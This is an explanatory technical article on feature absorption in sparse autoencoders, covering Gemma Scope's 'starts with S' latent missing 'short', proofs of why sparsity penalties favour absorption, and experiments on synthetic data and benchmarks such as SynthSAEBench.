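# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and its consequences for safety auditing

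## What a sparse autoencoder does and what feature absorption is

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into separate components that people can label and monitor. Feature absorption is a failure of SAEs in which a component that seems to track a general concept does not activate on some specific cases of it, and a more specific component carries the general information instead.

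The standard example is about spelling. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, can name the first letter of a word, so its internal activity must somewhere represent facts like "this word starts with S". One SAE for that model has a component that fires on most words beginning with S, and anyone who looked through those words would label it "starts with S". But it does not fire on "short". Instead, a component that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word fires. This second component supplies the information that the word starts with S, along with whatever else the model represents about "short". The language model can still identify the first letter of "short", so the gap is in the SAE's description of the model.

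Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reported this case and coined the term in *A is for Absorption*. Their project came out of LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, and they presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which later layers use in their computations. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

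A feature is a concept that the model itself represents. Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature has its own direction in this space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

a ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here a is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, which is zero for most features on most tokens. For "short", the sum would include a direction for "starts with S", a direction for the word itself, and presumably many more. The idea that activations are sums of this form is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys cases that fit it poorly, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, using two dimensions rather than one.

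SAEs are needed because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in small networks trained on artificial data. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one of these picks up a bit of the others.

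This interference is tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features that share a single dimension. As the features get rarer, a readout with a cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while no linear readout explains more than half of the variation in each. The information can therefore be preserved when features overlap, but recovering it requires a nonlinear method and a way to find the features' directions.

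### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE is an attempt to find those directions without labels. It takes in an activation a and computes two things:

z = σ(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row for each latent, a latent being one learned component of the SAE. Each row measures how far the activation points in some direction, b adds an offset, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, originally a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires when its entry in z is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent also has a column in the matrix D, and that column is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's column by its entry in z, sums the results, and adds a constant c to produce â, the SAE's reconstruction of a.

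A latent's encoder row and decoder column are usually separate learned parameters that don't have to match, so a latent can respond to one thing and contribute something else to the reconstruction. Absorption shows up as this kind of mismatch.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of activations so as to make a loss small. In the original recipe the loss for one activation is

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

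The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by λ. It pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from few latents, in the hope that those latents will match the features actually present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, multiplies each strength by the length of the latent's decoder column before adding it to the sum. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns, without changing the reconstruction.

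The L1 penalty has a known side effect. It charges for strength, so it drags strengths below their proper values even when the right latents are firing. Later designs control sparsity in other ways:

- TopK drops the penalty. For each token it keeps the K largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others.
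- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of firing latents directly. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses this design, and the SAE in the "short" example belongs to it.

All of these still favor encoding the same information with fewer active latents. In a TopK SAE the incentive is indirect, because replacing two active latents with one lets another latent activate and improve the reconstruction.

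Most SAEs are described by their width and L0. Width is the number of latents, which the designer chooses and usually sets far above the number of dimensions in the activation. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the widest SAE never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which is one reason not to treat width as a count of the features in the model.

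### Checking a latent against a feature

Much of the literature, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" for both a concept in the model and a component of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues use "feature" only for what the model represents, and "latent" for a learned part of the SAE, which may or may not match a feature. Absorption is hard to describe without this distinction, because the feature is present but its latent does not activate.

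Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check latents against. Researchers can instead test latents on first letters, because everyone agrees on which words start with S. A researcher can collect activations for a few thousand words, label each with its first letter, and fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction to separate the S words from the rest. Unlike the SAE, the probe is trained on labels. If the probe correctly classifies "short" as an S word but the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate, then the information is present in the model's activation and the latent failed to detect it.

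Precision and recall measure how well a latent works as a detector. Suppose a text contains 100 words that start with S, and a latent fires on 60 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 100%, because every word it fires on starts with S. Its recall is 60%, because it fires on 60 of the 100 S words. Anthropic's interpretability team uses "specificity" and "sensitivity" for roughly these two quantities. Absorption lowers recall and can leave precision unchanged.

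A probe shows that information is readable from an activation, but not that the model uses it or which latent carries it. To test this, researchers ablate a latent by setting it to zero, then run the rest of the model and measure how its output changes. They normally add the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the missing latent is the only difference. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent on the word "short", the model's preference for the letter S over other letters fell sharply, while ablating any other latent had very little effect. The large effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's contribution before ablating it.

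### What counts as absorption

Absorption arises between features that form a hierarchy, where a child feature is present only when its parent is. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S", because the word "short" always starts with S, but many other words do too. Similarly, "algebra" is a child of "mathematics".

The table shows two ways an SAE with one latent for the parent and one for the child can represent the two features.

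| | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Without absorption** | | |
| "Starts with S" latent | every word starting with S | the "starts with S" direction |
| "Short" latent | "short" | the "short" direction |
| **With absorption** | | |
| "Starts with S" latent | words starting with S, except "short" | the "starts with S" direction |
| "Short" latent | "short" | the "short" direction and the "starts with S" direction |

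Both arrangements rebuild the activation for "short" equally well, but the second needs only one latent instead of two, so a loss that rewards sparsity favours it. People want an SAE latent to fire on every case of its concept, but no term in the loss rewards this.

In the absorbed arrangement, the "starts with S" latent is the main latent, which best tracks the feature and which an auditor would name after it. The "short" latent is the absorbing latent. Absorption requires both that the main latent fails to fire on cases of the child and that the child's latent carries the parent's direction in its place. In partial absorption, a milder form, the main latent still fires on the child's cases but more weakly than it should.

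A latent's failure to fire on the concept it is labelled with therefore does not by itself show absorption. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported many such failures shortly before the term "feature absorption" existed. The team had Claude read 160,000 short passages for each of several concepts and pick out those where the concept was clearly relevant. The latents the team had earlier labelled with those concepts mostly did not fire anywhere in the selected passages. For example, a latent labelled "brain sciences" did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to regrow through scar tissue. Some of these failures could be absorption, but the team did not test whether a more specific latent was carrying a general "brain sciences" direction in those passages. The label may instead have been too broad for what the latent tracks. Anthropic leaned towards a related explanation,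 in which a family of latents covers the topic between them.

### Feature splitting

That reading is close to feature splitting, an older observation that one latent in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their SAE with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million.

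In the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l, but no single latent for all words that start with L. Either latent alone looks like a poor detector of the letter, but a classifier that uses both does markedly better because together they cover the concept. The split is clear from the latents' labels, and for some purposes two latents are more useful than one.

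*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes splitting and absorption in terms of sets. In splitting, the inputs that activate the broad latent are approximately the union of the inputs that activate the narrow ones, with almost no overlap between the narrow latents' inputs. In absorption, some part of the child concept lies outside the set of inputs that activate the parent's latent. Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a bad variant of splitting. In practice, it is harder to notice than a split into one latent for capital letters and another for lowercase. A "starts with S" latent that omits "short" looks complete, and the missing case is covered by a latent whose label doesn't mention spelling.

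Even ordinary splitting is not always harmless. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, although the model may act on that general category. Splitting can also occur when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset with exactly two underlying features, on which a randomly built set of 1,000 latents achieves a lower training loss than the best set of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Still, a person who finds all the pieces of a split concept can recombine them.

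### Two opposite uses of the word

In the original definition, the specific latent takes over the general feature's direction, leaving the general latent with gaps. Some later writing uses "absorption" for the reverse, where a broad direction absorbs specific features. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes absorption as the merging of correlated features into one latent, in which a feature disappears into a "more general" latent. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the word to a parent concept and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapsing into one shared direction, so that only the general concept keeps its latent.

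Both kinds of absorption occur, and they have different causes. In the original sense, the parent and child features each have a latent, and the pressure towards sparsity favours firing only one, which need not make the reconstruction any worse. In the other sense, a broad latent takes in a specific feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces one form of this to the reconstruction term, because an SAE with too few latents can lower its error by blending part of a correlated feature into an existing latent.

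In the collapse that Zhang and colleagues study, a single parent latent replaces several child latents, which lowers the sparsity penalty but increases the reconstruction error. They suppose that k children are present at once, each consisting of the shared parent direction plus a remainder of size α that belongs to that child alone. The sparsity penalty is λ for each firing latent, whatever its strength. One latent per child rebuilds the activation exactly, with a total penalty of λk. A single parent latent reduces the penalty to λ but loses the remainders, which adds an error of α²k. The single latent gives the lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 1.5 for three children and α equal to 1. This kind of collapse loses real detail, whereas no detail is lost when the "short" latent takes over the S direction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their threshold from the gaps that *A is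 for Absorption* measures, and an absorption rate in a recent paper is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it counts.

### Why a label can hide the gap

Auditors usually name a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Those passages are good evidence of what the latent responds to, but they do not show where it fails to fire. A latent labelled "harmful requests" might fire on all harmful requests or on an arbitrary portion of them, and the examples would look the same. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by having a language model write new passages similar to the ones that fire a given latent. Of 1,347 latents that had scored very well on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. That is a small share, but the study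 had to exclude latents that fire too rarely to supply enough examples, and an audit for rare behaviour may depend on those latents.

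## Mathematical arguments for why training produces absorption

An SAE can reconstruct the activation for "short" equally well with one latent or two, but using one incurs a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues formalized this argument in a proof for one parent feature and one child feature. In their setting, the loss falls steadily as the child's latent incorporates more of the parent's direction.

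### The proof for one parent and one child

Let f₁ be the parent's direction ("starts with S") and f₂ the child's ("short"). Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, so f₁·f₁ = f₂·f₂ = 1 and f₁·f₂ = 0. A feature that is present always has strength 1. The child never occurs without the parent, which leaves three kinds of input:

- f₁ + f₂ (parent and child), with probability p₁₁
- f₁ (parent alone), with probability p₁₀
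- neither, the rest of the time

The SAE has one latent per feature, a ReLU and no offsets. Chanin and colleagues do not search over all possible weights. They write down a family of SAEs indexed by a number δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The −δf₂ in the encoder weakens the parent's latent when the child is present. The δf₁ in the decoder puts back what this removes.

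When the input is f₁ alone, the parent's latent has strength (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1 and the child's has strength 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. When the input is f₁ + f₂, the parent's latent has strength (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and the child's has strength 1. The decoder then produces

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. When neither feature is present, both latents are inactive and the reconstruction is correctly zero.

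Only the L1 penalty changes. An input with both features costs (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ, and an input with the parent alone costs 1. On average,

sparsity cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Suppose the two features occur together on 5% of inputs and the parent occurs alone on 20%. Without absorption, the sparsity penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30. With full absorption, it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25. The main latent then fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so its recall falls to 80%. Its precision is still 100%, and the reconstruction error is zero in both cases.

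Absorption does not increase reconstruction error here, so it lowers the loss for any λ above zero. But collapsing several children into one parent latent lowers the loss only when λ exceeds the threshold that Zhang and colleagues derive.

### How the saving depends on the child's frequency

The derivative of the sparsity penalty with respect to δ is −p₁₁, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that absorption lowers the loss whenever the child occurs at all. The formula also implies that the pressure to absorb a very rare child is weak, though this is an inference and not a result in the paper. Full absorption reduces the penalty by p₁₁, no matter how often the parent occurs alone. The reduction is 0.05 for a child that occurs on 5% of inputs and 0.00001 for a child that occurs on one input in 100,000.

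Even a small gradient toward absorption could be enough if training runs long enough, because the reconstruction term is flat along the whole family and nothing else in this idealised loss opposes the change. Narrow latents do absorb in trained SAEs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports absorption spread over many latents, each covering only about 1% of the test tokens that the main latent misses, though this share is not the same as frequency in the training text. The proof also assumes that the child has its own latent, which a sufficiently rare child may not have.

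### Whether the saving is a loophole

One possible objection to the proof is that the drop in the sparsity penalty might come only from the child's decoder column getting longer. The column's length grows from 1 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The proof does not fix every column at length 1, and it does not weight each latent's activation by its column's length as Templeton and colleagues do.

It mostly doesn't. With strengths weighted by column length, an input with both features costs

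(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This decreases monotonically from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1. In the worked example, the loss with full absorption is now about 0.27 instead of 0.25, compared with 0.30 without absorption. Absorption still reduces the loss, but by about two fifths less than before.

The same calculation works when the parent's and child's directions are not at right angles. If their cosine similarity is c, the length of the child's column becomes √(1 + 2cδ + δ²). At δ = 0, the weighted cost changes at the rate −p₁₁(1 − c) as δ increases. Overlap between the directions weakens the pressure toward absorption, but only identical directions (c = 1) remove it.

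### SAEs without an L1 penalty

A small example shows the indirect incentive for absorption in a TopK SAE, to which the proof does not directly apply. Suppose K is 2 and a token contains a parent feature, its child and one unrelated feature, all at right angles and of strength 1. If each feature has its own latent, the SAE needs three latents but can keep only two, which leaves an error of 1. If the child's latent also includes the parent's direction, two latents can reconstruct all three features with no error.

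Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on artificial data where this arithmetic is easy to check. The parent occurs on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of ten unrelated features on 15% of all inputs, which makes 2.14 features per input on average. The SAE was limited to an average of 2 active latents per input. Absorption reduces the average it needs to 1.9, and the SAE learned to absorb.

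This incentive depends on slots being scarce, because a freed slot has no use if K exceeds the number of features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proves that when an SAE's L0 is below the true average number of active features, an SAE with one clean latent per feature is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so some small step towards mixed latents always reduces the error. The paper addresses the mixing of correlated features in general and not absorption by name, but a parent and its child are strongly correlated. It also concludes that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low, which would make scarcity the normal condition.

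The proof fits JumpReLU SAEs a little less neatly because their penalty counts firing latents. In the δ family, that count stays at two until the parent's latent stops firing, when it drops to one. The fully absorbed SAE still has a lower penalty than the clean one, but the penalty no longer falls gradually between the two. This evidently doesn't prevent absorption, since the SAE in the "short" example is a JumpReLU.

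### Whether separate latents could survive training

The δ family is a hand-picked path through the space of possible SAEs. The proof shows that the absorbed end of the path has a lower loss than the clean end, but not that training follows the path. Chanin and colleagues state that the SAE must learn weights of this form for the result to apply. No member of the family exactly minimises the loss, because an L1 penalty also shrinks every strength a little below its correct value. The proof therefore does not rule out another minimum in which the parent and child keep separate latents that fire together.

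Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, rules this out for an idealised SAE. It keeps the L1 penalty and fixes decoder columns at length 1, but it has no encoder, so each latent's strength on each input is whatever non-negative number makes the loss smallest. Dorrell derives a condition that every local optimum must meet, rather than comparing two solutions.

The condition constrains the angle θ between the decoder columns of a parent's latent and a child's latent. For each input on which the parent's latent is off, let r = a/ā − 1, where a is the activation of the child's latent and ā is its average over the whole dataset. The value of r is −1 where the child's latent is off and higher where it fires. The condition requires −cos θ to lie between the smallest and largest values of r.

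Two independent, sparse features satisfy the condition because each sometimes fires strongly while the other is off, so the range runs from −1 to beyond 1 and includes every possible cosine. Because "labrador" is a strict child of "dog", its latent is off whenever the "dog" latent is off. The range is then the single number −1, and the condition requires cos θ = 1. Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" therefore cannot be a local optimum unless they point in the same direction. This agrees with the rate −p₁₁(1 − c) above, which is also zero only when the directions coincide.

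Absorption repairs the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. The "dog" latent now fires on dogs other than labradors, and the two never fire together. For mutually exclusive latents, provided that some inputs activate none of them, the condition becomes

q₁(1 − cos θ₁) + q₂(1 − cos θ₂) + … ≤ 1

The sum for each latent runs over all the others, where q is the share of inputs on which the other latent fires and θ is the angle between the two. In the worked example, the cosine between the absorbed columns is about 0.71, so the sums are 0.05 × 0.29 ≈ 0.015 for the parent's latent and 0.20 × 0.29 ≈ 0.06 for the child's. Both are far below the limit of 1.

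On this account the "dog" latent has become a leftover category for all dogs without a latent of their own.

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, none violated the condition on the kind of web text used in training. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on code or on French and German Wikipedia, and they tended to be hierarchical. On code, for example, one whitespace latent fired on every input that activated another latent for nested indentation. We would expect this pattern if training removes parent–child pairs of latents on its own data but has no reason to remove them elsewhere. The evidence is indirect, though, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a dictionary can satisfy it through ordinary splitting without absorption. The derivation also leaves out the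 encoder, which restricts what the latents can do in a real SAE.

Dorrell's analysis also helps explain what is special about hierarchies. Representing two features that occur together with one latent along their sum reduces the sparsity penalty, from 2 to √2 if the features are at right angles. With unlimited latents, the optimum gives every datapoint its own latent. For independent features, the combination needs a third latent because each feature also occurs alone. A strict child never occurs without its parent, so its existing latent can take on the combined direction and the SAE needs no extra one.

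### Absorption as a place where training gets stuck

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) offers a different explanation. Its example is a "Dog" concept made up of four breeds (Border Collie, Golden Retriever, Husky and German Shepherd). Ideally, one latent fires on all four. With absorption, one latent fires only on Border Collies and another fires on the other three, and an auditor would probably label the second one "dog".

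One explanation for absorption relies on partial minima of the SAE's loss, which depends on both the encoder and the decoder. At a partial minimum, changing only the decoder can't lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while keeping the same latents firing on the same features. Changing both at once might still lower it.

Their smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. One latent fires on both features and outputs (½, ½) each time, while the other never fires. Each feature has a squared error of ½, for a total loss of 1, although one latent per feature would bring the loss to zero. Changing only the decoder can't lower the loss, because the average of the two features is the best it can output with this encoder. Changing only the encoder doesn't help either, as long as the first latent keeps firing on both features.

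Tang and colleagues prove that partial minima with loss above zero are common. One exists for every assignment of features to latents that some encoder can produce, provided each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent covers several features.

According to the theorem on absorption, if an encoder can give each parent concept one latent that covers all of its sub-concepts, then for any parent, an encoder can also produce the pattern in which one sub-concept has split off into its own latent. The proof shrinks the parent latent's encoder row until the sub-concept it responds to most weakly drops below the firing threshold, then adds a new latent aimed at that sub-concept. The construction needs a positive threshold, as in a JumpReLU SAE, because with a plain ReLU and no offsets, the parent latent would still fire on every sub-concept it fired on before.

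This is limited support for the claim that training produces absorption. The theorem shows that an encoder can produce the pattern, and the result on partial minima shows that training could stop there. Neither shows that training reaches it, and Tang and colleagues say that they have no convergence guarantees. They also assume that features are independent and extremely rare. With n features, each may be present on at most 1/n of inputs, so an input contains at most one feature on average, whereas the SAE in the "short" example fires 59 latents on an average token. Even at 1/n, their bound on the approximation error is as large as the worst possible reconstruction error, so the features would have to be rarer still for the bound to be informative.

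The rarity assumption allows the loss to be approximated using only inputs with a single feature present, but the δ proof depends on inputs where a parent and child feature are present together. In the unified theory, "Dog" is the set of its breeds and has no direction of its own, so the theory gives no reason for the Border Collie latent to carry a "dog" direction. The theorem therefore explains only half of the definition of absorption, the gap in the "dog" latent's recall.

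The two explanations also imply opposite effects from a better optimiser. In the δ proof, the absorbed SAE has a lower loss than the clean one, so a better optimiser would produce more absorption. In the unified theory, the absorbed SAE is stuck at a higher loss than it could reach, so a better optimiser would reduce absorption. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend restarting latents that never fire, to help training escape partial minima. Both effects could be real, but the closest thing to a direct test favours the lower-loss explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution on artificial data, with L0 set slightly too low, and training moved it away towards mixed latents.

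### Varying strengths and imperfect hierarchies

The δ proof fixes every feature's strength at 1, but real features presumably vary in strength. A fully absorbing latent adds the parent and child directions in one fixed ratio, so it cannot accurately reconstruct both a strong and a weak "starts with S" signal. Chanin and colleagues argue that the main latent then fires weakly to supply the difference. This pattern, called partial absorption, appears in their artificial-data experiments and still gives a lower loss than full separation.

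Strict hierarchy matters more to the argument. Suppose the child sometimes occurs without the parent, with probability p₀₁. On those inputs the child's latent wrongly adds δf₁ to the reconstruction, for a squared error of δ². Adding this to the loss and minimising over δ gives

δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁)

or full absorption if that exceeds 1. This is an extension of the proof and not part of it. If parent and child occur together on 5% of inputs, the child occurs alone on 0.25%, and λ is 0.05, the best δ is 0.5. The formula only compares members of the δ family, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Exceptions to the hierarchy limit absorption, and a heavier sparsity penalty overrides them.

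First-letter features in language models may not form hierarchies as strict as the "short" example suggests. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* checked whether absorbing latents fire only on inputs that also activate the main latent, as they would if the main latent's concept contained theirs. None did, and the paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. But full absorption would produce the same result even under a perfect hierarchy, because the main latent does not fire on the inputs where the absorbing latent replaces it. A sharper test would check whether an absorbing latent for S also fires on words that do not start with S.

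## Experiments on artificial data with known features

Tests on a language model rely on probes to identify which features are present, but probes are trained estimates and can be wrong. Artificial data remove this uncertainty. A researcher picks a direction for each feature, decides at random which features are present in each example, and adds up their directions to make an activation. The SAE receives only these sums, but the researcher has a record of the features in each one and can count exactly how often a latent fails to fire when its feature is present.

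The researcher can also add or remove a hierarchy among the features without changing anything else, which isn't possible with the features of a trained language model.

### Four features

Chanin and colleagues used four features in a 50-dimensional space, all at right angles to each other and of strength 1. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. The task is about as easy as it could be, since there is no superposition and the SAE has as many latents as features.

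When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent fired for one feature, and its decoder column pointed in that feature's direction.

Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, so that it could occur only when feature 0 did, but kept its overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 now fired when feature 0 occurred alone, but not when feature 1 was also present. The latent for feature 1 still fired at the right times, but its decoder column became a mixture of the directions for features 0 and 1. The latents for features 2 and 3 did not change.

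These are the same rates as in the worked example for the proof, so the main latent's recall is 80% and its precision is 100%. The runs differed only in the dependence between the two features, which is good evidence that the hierarchy caused the gap. The proof did not establish whether training would find the absorbed solution, but in this experiment it did, with λ at only 0.00003.

### Partial absorption

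Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a parent whose strength varied around 1. The main latent no longer switched off completely every time the child was present:

| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Main latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The numbers are consistent with decoder columns of length 1. At a strength of 1.27, the absorbing latent supplies 1.00 of the child's direction and about 0.78 of the parent's, because 1.00² + 0.78² ≈ 1.27². The main latent supplies the rest of the parent's direction, which is 0.22 for a parent of strength 1.00 and 0.12 for one of strength 0.90. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the absorbing latent already supplies slightly too much of the parent's direction, so the main latent does not activate.

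The main latent's output is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the parent is present. When the child is also present, a parent at three quarters of its usual strength produces no signal, and one at full strength produces less than a quarter of the usual signal. Anyone who ignores weak firings as noise would miss the parent in both cases.

A second variation relaxed the hierarchy, so that the parent was absent in 5% of the child's occurrences. When both were present, the main latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, so a detector that counts any firing above zero would still find the parent. By the same arithmetic, about a third of the parent's direction had moved into the child's latent. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.95 and added roughly 0.3 of the absent parent to the reconstruction.

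### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

In the strict hierarchy, the SAE learned weights of the form the proof assumes. The mismatch between encoder and decoder is in the main latent's encoder row and the absorbing latent's decoder column. For the two independent features, the encoder row and decoder column match.

The mismatch is potentially useful because anyone can inspect an SAE's weights without labelled data. Chanin and colleagues suggest using it to detect absorption, and perhaps to work out which features are parents of which. They also warn that a mismatch can have other causes. Superposition can produce one, because if two features' directions overlap, an encoder row that responds to only one of them has to point partly away from the other, whether or not the features form a hierarchy.

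The mismatch may also be hard to see in practice. With full absorption and two features of equal strength, the cosine between a latent's row and column is about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. But the real "short" latent's decoder column has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, so absorption turns the column by about 7 degrees. Zhang and colleagues measured a median cosine of 0.94 (about 20 degrees) between row and column for a set of latents in an SAE for Pythia-160m, another small open model. The two figures come from different SAEs, but they suggest that an absorbing latent may not have an unusually large mismatch. Checking whether the column is tilted towards a particular suspected parent would be more informative. Main latents might be easier to spot, since the encoder row of a parent with many absorbed children has a negative component for each child.

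### Absorption in TopK SAEs

The BatchTopK SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on twelve features shows the same mismatch, although it has no L1 penalty. They used more features here because an SAE with only four latents is too small for BatchTopK, which doesn't learn the correct features when K, the limit on active latents per input, is large relative to the SAE's width. Their text gives K as 2, but a caption gives it as 12. Only 2 fits the explanation that absorption frees up scarce slots, since the SAE has one latent per feature and a limit of 12 would let all of them be active at once.

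Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse pattern, where one parent latent replaces the latents of its children. They first compared the loss of the two arrangements for 30 combinations of family size and child-specific detail. The arrangement with the lower loss switched within about 5% of the point their formula predicts. This involved no training, so it mainly confirms the arithmetic. They then trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, and in 12 of them the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity level. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what was distinctive about each child. So the formula predicts what trained SAEs do fairly well for small families, and less well for large ones.

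### More features than dimensions

Larger artificial datasets make absorption harder to isolate, because SAEs fail on them in other ways too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on an average input. They gave each SAE the correct width and the correct L0. With all features equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, while still explaining about 67% of the variance. (A Matryoshka SAE is one whose nested subsets of latents must each rebuild the activation on their own.)

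Korznikov and colleagues then let the features' frequencies range from about 6% of inputs down to about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Absorption can't explain the missing features, because the features had no hierarchy. The result still matters for absorption, because a child feature can absorb its parent only if the child has a latent, and rare features often had none even though the SAE had enough latents for them.

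Plascencia (2026) included hierarchies in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* but did not find the clean pattern from the four-feature experiment. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. Plascencia varied the share of pairs in which one feature required the other, from none to all, and trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty. None recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that closely matched a mixture of two features, as the absorbing latent does in the four-feature experiment. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but for a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Adding hierarchy made little difference. Neither doubling the training time for one group of SAEs nor training another 3,300 SAEs with a more standard procedure helped.

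This is a good reason not to assume that results from four orthogonal features hold in a crowded space. It is a weaker test of absorption, because the SAEs were hardly sparse. On an average input, between 23% and 48% of their latents fired, counting even very weak activations, while only 2–3% of the true features were present. By contrast, the SAE in the "short" example fires 59 of its roughly 16,000 latents. Absorption reduces the number of latents an SAE uses, so we should expect less of it in SAEs that use so many.

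### SynthSAEBench

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 34 of them are present on an average input. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees and the other 5,504 are outside the trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. Two children of the same parent never occur together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Feature frequencies follow a power law from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, and weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

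Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are presumably too narrow as well. They trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. They then matched every latent to the true feature whose direction was closest and scored it as a detector of that feature, using F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

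F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The main latent in the four-feature experiment, with perfect precision and 80% recall, would score 0.89.

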